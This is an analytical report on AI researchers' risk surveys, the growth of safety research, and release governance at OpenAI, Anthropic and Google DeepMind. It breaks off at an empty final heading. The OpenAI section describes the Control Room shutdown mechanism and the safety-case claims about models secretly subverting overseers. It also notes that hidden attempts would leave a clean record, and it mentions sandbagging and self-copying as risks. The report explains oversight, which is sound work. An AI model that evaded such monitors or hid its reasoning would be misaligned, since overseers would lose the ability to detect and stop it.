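Critics of the AI Impacts survey say that its questions encouraged alarm. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading them. Some questions required respondents to assume that machines will eventually outperform people at every task, and he doubted that most respondents would do a careful risk analysis. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted it, because the questions did not specify how human extinction would come about. Others pointed out that AI Impacts has received money from funders close to effective altruism.

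Katja Grace, who led the survey, told Scientific American that it is important to know whether most AI researchers take existential risk seriously, and that at least one survey should ask them. She added that she has also written about the arguments against expecting AI to drive humanity extinct. This is a fair defence of asking the question, but the answers are still imprecise because they depend on its wording. In an earlier round, in 2022, the typical estimate was 5% for extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question specified people losing control of AI, as Fortune reported. A narrower event cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so the wording must have affected the answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, reports a more extreme case from the 2023 survey, in which two descriptions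 of AI able to do people's work produced median arrival dates more than 69 years apart.

O'Donovan and colleagues avoided this problem by not suggesting any answers to respondents. They also criticised AI Impacts for treating researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. But their own method has weaknesses. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgment shaped the categories and that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", since more people wrote about controlling advanced AI. Few respondents explained what misuse they had in mind, so that category could include anything from cheating on homework to building a weapon. The survey also asked for only one worry, so it didn't record any others people had.

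O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology", a phrase they take from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They mean that researchers worry mainly about how people will use AI and the harm that will follow, and much less about superintelligence. Their survey is better evidence of what researchers worry about than of what they think AI is, since 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and only 24% disagreed. Researchers who thought it inevitable were more likely to worry about existential risk or alignment (5% against 1%).

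Two-thirds of the respondents thought that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' effects. According to Tech Brew (2025), four in ten opposed developing AI as quickly as possible, while 29% were in favour.

### More recent opinion

The large surveys predate the incidents of 2026, so opinion has probably shifted. The technology site Cybernews surveyed 103 published AI researchers between October 1 and 9, 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, nearly four in ten wanted developers to slow down work on the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), apparently describing the same survey, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop this work.

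About 64% of the Cybernews respondents found it very or somewhat plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Yet 49% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, while 29% expected it to be bad, and most thought the major risks came from what people might do with AI. So even in late 2026, many researchers were seriously worried about advanced AI but were generally optimistic and focused on misuse. With only 103 respondents, any of these figures could easily be off by ten percentage points.

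Petitions are another sign of opinion, though a biased one, because only people who agree sign. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies backed "Pacing the Frontier", which urged the US government to support an international system for slowing AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Fortune put the number above 1,300 by September. The petition shows that the safety debate has reached many people inside the labs, but it doesn't show what a typical employee thinks.

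### What do people inside the labs say?

None of the opinion surveys above reports results separately for frontier lab staff or includes a question about how often researchers consult people who work on safety. O'Donovan and colleagues compared industry with academia, but industry includes thousands of firms that train no frontier models. Even specialist samples contain few lab employees. Only 9 of the 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of how experts rank AI risks, said they worked at a frontier AI company.

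The closest thing to a direct question about involving outsiders comes from *New Survey*, published in June 2023 by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues invited 92 experts from labs, universities and civil society to rate 50 practices that labs might adopt, and 51 replied. Of these, 98% agreed that labs should commission outside audits before deploying powerful models. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents from labs agreed with the 50 practices more on average (1.54) than academics did (1.16).

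The researchers had picked the experts by hand for their knowledge of AI safety and governance, so the 98% does not represent the views of lab employees in general. Of the 33 who agreed to be named, 11 worked at Google DeepMind, one at Anthropic and none at OpenAI. Checks that a lab commissions itself, such as audits and outside red teams, ranked near the top of the proposals. Some proposals that would tell other people about a release, or give them a say, ranked near the bottom. Notifying the government before a release was 46th out of 50, warning people whom a model would harm was 47th, and letting researchers from rival labs examine it was 48th. On average, respondents still favoured all three, but less strongly.

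*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a survey of 524 researchers with papers at the top conferences. A strong majority wanted the field to prioritise safety research and institutions to review work before publishing it.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 people and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at frontier labs, four had previously, and nine were academics. The interviews were about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design still better ones, faster each time. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

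Everyone who worked at a lab said that they regularly discussed this scenario with colleagues and that managers encouraged them to. One was impressed that the leaders "talk openly" about these worries and bring them up themselves. Academics were more sceptical and had often given it little thought. One said that raising it at a university could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Some lab researchers attributed the gap to their first-hand experience of fast progress. More sceptical participants replied that labs depend on investors and so have a reason to exaggerate what their models will do. People who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to take a job at a lab.

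This suggests, contrary to the usual claim, that the arguments about advanced AI are better known inside the labs than in the universities. But the sample leans towards people who have thought about the subject. Field and colleagues recruited ten of the 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations, and MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, funded the project. They also did not ask anyone about consulting outsiders. The closest of their 14 main questions was whether participants and their colleagues talk regularly about automated AI research, and people can do that without consulting anyone outside the company.

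Some senior people at AI companies exchange ideas with outside researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark of Anthropic as co-authors, alongside Hinton, Bengio and researchers from several AI policy groups. But writing a paper together gives the outside authors no say over a model's release.

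Staff have recently become more outspoken with their managers. After the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 and accused the labs of "gambling with our lives", reporters spoke to a dozen employees at several companies for The Irish Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Six of them said that some workers were urging top executives to pause development until there are proper safeguards. An Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat that Coxon had only made public "what we've all been saying".

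Others may keep quiet about their concerns. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a marketing agency's poll in which 82% of AI workers said they had held back a concern about safety, capability or accuracy in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. This is weak evidence, because "AI workers" could mean almost anyone in the industry and accuracy is much broader than safety.

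Two surveys focused on frontier-lab staff, and both were about reporting concerns. In *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the host described a survey by a nonprofit that supports employees who report dangers or wrongdoing. Most of the insiders did not know whether their company had an internal policy for such reports, and about half doubted that they could judge whether something they had seen was a serious cause for concern. The nonprofit, now called AIWI, has since opened an anonymous survey for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers what stops people from speaking up and how companies evaluate the concerns they raise. AIWI has promised to publish a report.

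## How much do safety research and other AI research mix?

Published papers show more fully than surveys how many researchers work on safety, where they publish and who they write with. Judging by these papers, safety has become an ordinary subject in AI research within a few years, and the organised safety community does a small part of the work. We know much less about how often safety researchers work with capability researchers, because the main study of collaboration compares safety with AI ethics instead.

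### Safety papers at the main conferences

One team used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 to 2026 at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the three leading machine learning conferences, all of which are peer-reviewed. The model assigned each paper to one of four classes based on its title and abstract: AI safety, reliability and explainability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. Because every paper had to be put in a class, general capabilities is a catch-all that covers far more than the frontier labs' capability research.

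The model labelled 2,328 papers (4.2%) as safety research. The share rose from 0.3% (nine papers) in 2019 to 8.3% (999 papers) in 2026. It rose especially fast between 2023 and 2024, soon after ChatGPT came out.

Even people find it hard to separate safety from reliability, and the model classified papers from their abstracts alone. Each paper got only one class, so the count cannot show how many papers pursue both safety and capability. The 2026 figure leaves out NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place, though the three conferences have had similar shares. The team also left out workshops, preprints and blog posts, where much safety work appears.

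Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, found much the same trend in 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when they overtook AI ethics papers at 6.0%. Silva also checked the labels against those of a second language model, and they matched 98% of the time on whether a paper belonged to safety or ethics. They matched less often on whether safety was a real goal of a paper or a side note, the judgment Silva used to exclude 990 of 3,172 candidate safety papers. Silva's count may also share some mistakes with the previous one, since both relied on DeepSeek models and defined safety in nearly the same way.

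The Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University project, trained a classifier to pick out articles on anything commonly linked to AI safety or security. In *Still a drop in the bucket*, it estimated that about 45,000 such articles came out between 2018 and 2023. Yearly output more than quadrupled over that time, but AI research as a whole was also growing, and safety still made up only about 2% of it.

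The three-conference study also measured how many safety papers had links to the organised safety community. It used a search of each paper's first page and acknowledgements for names on a list of known safety organisations, training programmes and funders, with a language model checking each match. Full text was available for 954 of the 999 safety papers from 2026, and 150 of those, or about 16%, had a link. Since safety papers made up 8.3% of all accepted papers, about 1.3% of accepted papers were safety papers with such a link.

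The true figure is higher. The team estimated that it missed about a tenth of affiliations, and including them would bring the share to just under 1.5%. It also could not detect links to organisations missing from its list, or advice that nobody acknowledged. But a link can be slight, such as a grant that paid for part of one author's time.

In 2019 five of the nine safety papers had a link to the network, compared with about one in six by 2026. So most people who now write safety papers neither work at a safety organisation nor get money from the usual safety funders, and the subject has spread well beyond the people who started it. But those people are still a very small group within AI research, and most researchers could go to a conference without coming across their work.

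Whether the first reading is right depends on what the new papers are about. Nearly half of the 2,328 are on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) or alignment training (which includes methods like RLHF). A researcher can do either without having a view on catastrophic risk. Silva found only 28 papers out of 2,182 on four subjects closer to the fears behind the field: scheming (models hiding their aims), tests for dangerous capabilities, biological weapons, and ways to control a model that may be working against its makers. The three-conference count includes 101 papers on those subjects, still only about 4% of the safety total. Much of that work never goes to a conference, so the real share is probably larger.

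### Who writes with whom?

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship because people who write a paper together have almost always spoken to each other, which isn't true of people who publish at the same conference. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and kept the 6,442 that contained at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms and that a language model judged relevant.

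They then scored each paper by dividing its number of safety terms by its total number of safety and ethics terms, so a paper with three safety terms and one ethics term would score 0.75. They labelled papers that scored 1 purely safety, papers that scored 0 purely ethics, and the rest mixed. They labelled authors the same way, using all of each author's papers, and linked any two who had written together. In this network, 83.1% of collaborations were between people from the same camp.

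Roytburg and Miller concluded that contact between AI safety and AI ethics research depends on a handful of people and could easily break down. They traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher, and found that the best-connected 1% of authors appeared in 58.0% of those chains.

Roytburg and Miller have better evidence that safety and ethics research are divided than that a few people bridge them. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random among the same authors, the top 1% of authors were still on 52.9% of the co-authorship chains. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few prolific people having many co-authors, and has little to do with safety or ethics. The stronger evidence is that 16.9% of safety and ethics researchers could reach each other within five steps, against 21.5% with shuffled labels. But 51% of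 the authors in the network counted as mixed, since one term from the other field's vocabulary was enough, so the two fields are probably less separate than these figures suggest.

The study measures the gap between safety and AI ethics. It cannot show how far safety researchers are from capability researchers, because Roytburg and Miller removed papers about neither safety nor ethics before they drew the network. They also left out authors with only one remaining paper, so someone who wrote nine papers on faster training and one on resisting attacks would not appear, even though such people connect safety with capability research.

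The gap between safety and ethics research still matters because a lab that consults only safety researchers may hear little about present harms. Silva found that 11% of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. None of the 2,182 safety papers named Black communities, even though some ethics papers had shown that filters for toxic language harm speakers of African American English. Silva's definition put most work on bias in the ethics class, which explains part of the difference. The two fields also share some concerns: *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 3,550 papers and found concern about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance in both.

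*What holds AI safety together?*, by a group of social science PhD students, maps co-authorship in 200 papers that safety researchers regard as central. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most of these papers, but elite universities were better connected. Fewer than 10% of the authors had more than one affiliation, yet they made up over 60% of the quarter of authors who did most to connect the rest. Most of them had moved between sectors in mid-career.

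Readers objected that 200 papers was too few and that fellowship programmes, whose mentors come from labs and universities, might distort the result. One asked for a similar map of capability research. The students were considering it but worried it would not show whether the pattern in safety was unusual.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, covered generative AI research as a whole, including capability work. They found little co-authorship between five leading AI companies and six American universities, although people often move between them. If that is right, universities probably influence companies more through hiring than through joint projects. Safety researchers who join a company bring their ideas with them, but publication records don't show this.

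### How much of the labs' own work is safety?

Safety seems to make up a larger share of the companies' published research than of the universities'. Strauss and colleagues examined papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and divided the credit for each among its authors' institutions. Safety and reliability made up about 16% of the company papers and 12% of the university papers. They counted work on bias and factual errors in this category, so these shares cannot be compared with the conference counts.

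Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collected 59 research posts from OpenAI's website, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, and had a language model judge from the titles whether each was about safety. Over the years, the share about safety had fallen markedly at Anthropic, risen at OpenAI and risen slightly at DeepMind. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from around 2023, and that Anthropic and OpenAI might now look equal if judged on their research output alone.

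The comparison has several problems, some of which Finke admitted. A post on a company's front page differs from an entry in an index of papers. Readers pointed out that Anthropic publishes much of its safety work on a separate alignment blog, which Finke had not searched. DeepMind also does a lot of science unrelated to its language models and is free to publish it, which makes its safety share look smaller.

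A more basic objection in the comments was that frontier labs rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable. Finke had expected successful results to come out after about six months. For example, if a lab has 20 safety projects and 80 capability projects, and publishes half of the safety projects and one in eight of the others, its website will list ten of each. Safety will then look like half of its research when it is a fifth.

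Labs hold back safety work too. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. Staff may also not want to go through the process of writing a paper, according to *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a review of work at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. The share of published research that is about safety could therefore overstate or understate how much of labs' research is about safety. It probably overstates it, because labs have such a strong commercial reason to hide capability research.

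In March 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson reported in Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI would not say how many of their staff worked on safety. Olson asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, to estimate the number from LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Glass.ai found 373 people in full-time safety work among more than 11,000 employees, or a little over 3%. Of the 373, 119 were at Anthropic.

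The three labs that replied said the estimates were too low but gave no figures. Anthropic said that the estimate for its staff "materially understates" how many people spend their days reducing the risks of advanced AI, because safety runs through all its key teams. That may well be true, but it is impossible to check. Glass.ai tried to be generous, counting people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts and people who hunt for bugs in return for rewards. But it probably missed safety staff who keep little information online. The 11,000 also includes salespeople, lawyers and others who do no research, so safety's share of the research staff must be higher than 3%, perhaps much higher.

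Computing power limits how many experiments a safety team can run, but papers and headcounts don't measure it. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a new team working on how to align AI systems far more capable than people. Olson notes that the company dissolved the team within a year.

### Is the safety community insular?

Some critics blame the safety community for its distance from other researchers. Transformer describes a field with its own funders, training programmes, online forums and social circles. One donor, Coefficient Giving, which also funds Transformer, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. It appears under its old name, Open Philanthropy, in the acknowledgements of 120 of the safety papers in the three-conference count, more than ten times as many as any other philanthropic funder.

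Many safety researchers publish first on LessWrong, a forum of the rationalist community, or its selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Even professional alignment researchers must earn existing members' trust before they can join the Alignment Forum. In 2023 David Krueger listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave him for avoiding ordinary machine learning conferences, including "We don't know how to write ML papers" and "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

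Critics say this harms the research. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore the established literature and reinvent its methods. Another group of researchers compared studies of scheming in AI with attempts to teach apes language 50 years ago, when confirmation bias misled capable scientists. They noted that most papers on scheming came from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected very powerful AI soon. The group takes the risk seriously and wants better evidence for it.

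Safety researchers who skip peer review mainly argue that it is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which "at the frontier is like three years in the rest of the world." Someone who expects AGI within two years has little reason to wait for reviewers. Many other machine learning researchers also rely on preprints, and reviewing at the big conferences has become so poor that ICML condemned reviewers who leave the job to ChatGPT.

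Safety researchers who work outside universities can still be close to the labs. Transformer's reporter thought it would be hard to find a safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area without close friends, colleagues or partners in the same office or at a frontier lab. People with these ties can influence a lab informally, without any record of it in a paper. The ties also make it harder for them to judge the lab impartially. If the labs hear from any outsiders, they are likely to hear from these people well before a sociologist or a union.

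Another reply is that the charge treats one community as the whole subject. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched two large databases of academic literature for AI papers about safety, robustness or alignment, and followed the references of 11 influential papers to find more. They read 383 of the results closely and sorted them by the kind of risk each addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, including problems such as classifiers failing when some of their training labels are wrong. The smallest group dealt with undesirable behaviour and included the papers on malevolent superintelligence.

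They argued that most of this is ordinary engineering safety applied to a new technology. Reliability under bad conditions, resistance to attack and operation within set limits are long-standing concerns in aviation and nuclear power. They also warned that if people equate safety with the fear of extinction, engineers who reject that fear may reject safety measures too. They wanted a broader field and did not ask anyone to stop studying extreme risks.

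Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review is good evidence that safety research did not begin with LessWrong, but it doesn't settle whether the field is insular. They left out the forums and most preprints, where the insular part of the field publishes, and ended their search in November 2023, before the sharpest growth in safety papers. Their result also depends on a wide definition of safety. The three-conference count would have classed much of the work on noise and outliers as reliability instead. Under the wide definition, AI researchers have mixed safety with their other work for decades, with InstructGPT among the review's leading examples, but under the narrow one they have mostly done so since 2023.

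## Who decides on a release inside a lab?

Whether safety researchers have any say in a model's release depends on the lab's safety framework and on who makes the final decision under it. Counts of papers and staff cannot show this. At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, senior people inside the company make the final decision. Most safety staff test the model, write reports and give advice, although Anthropic also needs the approval of one officer responsible for carrying out its framework.

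### OpenAI

Under the procedure OpenAI described in November 2026, a new model starts in a sandbox. It must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. The Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process.

Some checks start during research. OpenAI now runs a service called Control Room, which can halt a model's work anywhere on its research computers. Each research job, such as a training experiment, gets an ID when it starts. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the ID is still valid. If a monitoring system finds a problem, Control Room cancels the ID, and the model stops producing output within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, nothing runs. Raj (2026) reported in *Stopped in 35 secs* that any research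 job in which a model acts as an agent must also have an approved safety case.

A safety case begins with a claim, for instance that a model will not secretly work against the company. Its writers break this into smaller claims and give evidence for each, so that a reviewer can look for the weakest. The four claims that Apollo Research is checking at OpenAI, which thezvi lists, give an idea of the form:

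- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its overseers.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

A clean record of internal use means little unless the claim about detection is also true, because a model that hid its attempts well would also leave a clean record. That claim may be getting more difficult to defend. According to the Greek technology site InfoCom, OpenAI has found that models become harder to monitor as they grow more capable.

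OpenAI admits that it is difficult to make safety cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability adds its own complexity. Control Room can confirm that somebody approved a safety case, but not that the argument is sound.

Before a release, OpenAI also tests whether the model has reached the High or Critical threshold in one of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), High means that a model could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and Critical means that it could open up unprecedented ones. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), Astra was the first model the company rated Critical, for its hacking ability. The decision then takes four steps.

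1. Staff write a Capabilities Report, on whether the model has crossed a threshold, and a Safeguards Report, on how the protections against misuse and accidents work.

2. The Safety Advisory Group reads both reports and judges how much risk remains. It can recommend approving the release, testing further or strengthening the protections.

3. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, accepts or rejects the recommendation.

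4. The Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The advisory group therefore has no veto. It may ask outside experts for an opinion on the evidence but does not have to. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for complying with AI laws, similarly lists consultation of internal and external experts as one of several sources for a risk assessment, alongside tests, literature reviews and market analyses.

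The thresholds also cover only some of the risks people worry about. OpenAI tracks a risk when it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. It is still researching some dangers that come up often in the safety debate, such as models deliberately underperforming on tests or copying themselves without permission, and the framework sets no release conditions for them. OpenAI removed large-scale persuasion by AI from the framework and handles that risk through usage rules and investigations.

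OpenAI has also reorganised the people who do this work. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving as the company merged safety and research under one vice president. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) noted that OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. A merger could bring safety staff closer to the models and let them object earlier. It could also leave them reporting to someone whose success depends on producing better models. The four steps above could stay the same in either case.

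### Anthropic

Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, and METR's index of such policies, *Published company policies*, still listed it as the latest in November.

In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy removed the company's public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless it had measures in place to keep the risks at an acceptable level. That commitment, which opens *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), applied whatever other companies did. Anthropic also stopped writing lists of required controls for future, more dangerous models, having come to think such lists were too rigid.

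Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives a collective action problem as the reason, since each company's best choice depends on what the others do. If one developer paused to build protections while others went ahead without them, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research, which could make the world more dangerous. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

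The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry ought to do. For models that could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to keep its current protections, which include software that blocks dangerous exchanges, and expects them to meet its recommendation for the industry.

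Anthropic's recommendations for all developers and its own commitments are much further apart for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even the best-resourced attackers could not use or steal such a model to cause a catastrophe. It also recommends that developers restrict what their own employees, including the chief executive, can do. For itself, Anthropic promises ambitious security research, complete logs of important development work, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and published reports with outside review. These are serious measures, but Anthropic does not promise that they will be enough.

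Anthropic now explains its decisions in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Its own experts draft each report, colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders to comment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any deployment or development that depends on it can go ahead. After deciding, they send the decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect a majority of the board.

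Anthropic can release a new model between Risk Reports. If the model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, the company must publish a separate analysis of the model's risks. For other models, the officer's duties include approving the release on the basis of the existing assessments.

The Responsible Scaling Officer is therefore the closest thing to an internal veto at any of the three labs. But the officer is an employee, and the policy has no procedure for a disagreement with the chief executive. The officer also does not have to come from a safety team. Jared Kaplan was already Anthropic's chief science officer and one of its founders when he took the job in October 2024, so he was responsible for capability research as well. That may give the officer enough standing to stop a release, but it also leaves one person to weigh both sides of the argument.

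The board and the Trust have a stronger role when marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what other companies' models already create, plays a major part in justifying its release. Both bodies must then explicitly approve the Risk Report. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, points out that Anthropic can use these reports to signal that it considers the industry's risk unacceptably high, even as it decides to proceed.

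Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to demand an external review of a report, and it must approve the reviewers. Otherwise, Anthropic must arrange such a review only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out so much that a reader could not judge its conclusions.

A model crosses that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of AI's own contribution. In the company's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, an effective increase of 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double speed, the increase in one year would be 9 × 9 = 81 times.

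In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a constant pace of progress does not meet the threshold for compulsory outside review, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. AI could therefore do a great deal of Anthropic's research without triggering a review. Anthropic argues that the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and that AI which only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere gives no reason to expect that.

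When a review happens, reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and are asked to comment within 30 days. Anthropic can act before they respond, though it hopes to move towards finishing reviews before the board considers a report. Anthropic bars reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or a relative, partner or housemate who works there. This probably excludes quite a few of the best-qualified people, because the Bay Area's safety researchers and lab staff are so closely connected.

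### Google DeepMind

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), published on April 17, uses critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds protections. Staff run early-warning tests to see whether a model is approaching one. When a model reaches a relevant level, the company reviews a safety case before launching it externally. Google DeepMind (2025) extended this review to large internal deployments of models that can do advanced AI research.

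At Google, a model's release needs approval from the Launch Review forum, according to the company's *AI responsibility update 2026* (2026). Google reviews the applications built on a model separately, so a model the forum has approved could still face questions when a product team wants to use it.

Google also has standing safety councils. The February 2025 version of the framework named three that might have to approve the plan for dealing with a dangerous capability: DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Safety Compliance Council. DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg led the AGI Safety Council. On paper, the councils have more power than OpenAI's advisory group, because they can approve a plan and the advisory group can only recommend one. But approving a plan for containing a risk doesn't mean approving a release, and it is hard to tell from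 outside how often the councils and the forum disagree, or whose view prevails.

Frontier Risk's critical review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the April revision an improvement overall, mainly because it added new capability levels and tighter security against insiders. But it found the new governance section thin and criticized the framework for still relying on the company's own judgment, with little outside accountability.

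### Meta, Microsoft and xAI

These arrangements are fairly typical. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared the frameworks of twelve companies, including Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

Under Microsoft's framework, staff write a recommendation arguing that they have reduced a model's risk to a low or medium level and that its benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Executive officers or their delegates make the final decision. Meta also leaves the decision to senior managers, who can ask for more tests or protections. The framework that xAI published in August 2025 relied more on numerical limits. A model had to answer fewer than one in 20 dangerous requests and lie in fewer than half of the cases on the MASK honesty test. Such limits are easier to check than a committee's judgment, but a model could meet the MASK limit while lying in nearly half of the cases.

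### The procedures side by side

Kumari compared the same three labs in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* and observed that most testing still happens within the companies.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | Mainly its own staff | Mainly its own staff | Mainly its own staff |
| Who advises? | Safety Advisory Group | Staff who criticise the Risk Report, and usually some trusted outsiders | Internal experts, and outside ones as needed |
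| Who decides? | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The Launch Review forum |
| Who can overrule the decision? | The board | The board; it and the Trust must approve if the case rests on marginal risk | Google's management |
| Can the safety team alone block a release? | No | No, but the Responsible Scaling Officer can withhold approval | Unclear from outside |
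| Must the lab seek outside advice? | No | Only for some heavily redacted reports, or if the Trust asks | No general duty |

For most releases, all three companies could follow their frameworks without consulting outsiders. They often consult them voluntarily, and they can mostly choose whom to consult.

### What if a rival is less careful?

OpenAI and Anthropic both allow for the possibility that a competitor will release something dangerous, but in opposite ways. OpenAI commits to a set of requirements but may relax them if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to confirm first that the risks have changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, to check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to remain more protective than the other developer.

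Since February, Anthropic has had no unconditional commitment, but it accepts stricter duties in certain situations. If it has a model past the automated research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary. If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to keep up but will not necessarily delay.

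The conditions are hard to meet. The first duty depends on a lead that is hard to prove because rivals keep their best models secret, and one careless company is enough to cancel the second. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether a condition holds. It also says it remains free to pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider doing so.

Other labs have taken rivals into account in different ways. Google warned in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. In its 2025 framework, Meta classed a model as critical only if it would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack. A model no more useful to an attacker than one already on the market would not meet that definition, so Meta would not have to relax its rules for critical models to release it.

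The labs' main reason is that unilateral caution badly hurts the careful company and may not make anyone safer. If anyone can already download a model that can help people build a weapon, a second company that withholds an equally capable model protects almost nobody and loses customers, staff and influence over how the industry behaves. OpenAI says it suffered this kind of disadvantage when it suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, without knowing whether other labs had comparable standards. Its leaders now propose common standards that would let companies take more precautions without falling behind, as InfoCom reported on December 1, 2026, but the proposal leaves open who would enforce them.

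Critics object that such clauses can let one company's carelessness lower standards at every lab. Five labs could each release a model because it adds little to the risk from the other four, even though the five releases together create that risk. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival limits how far it can relax its safeguards, but it could keep that promise by being only slightly more careful than a reckless lab. Each company also judges for itself whether its rivals are careless, at a time when it wants to release its own model.

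The labs can answer that an unconditional promise is worth little if the company will drop it under pressure, and that a clause stated in advance is at least honest. That seems fair, and using the clause requires OpenAI to acknowledge it publicly and Anthropic to get approval from its board and Trust. But companies would still be judging one another. Anthropic partly concedes this problem, since it thinks third parties should ideally decide which developers have to justify the safety of their systems and whether their arguments are good enough.

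### Did the lab follow its own rules?

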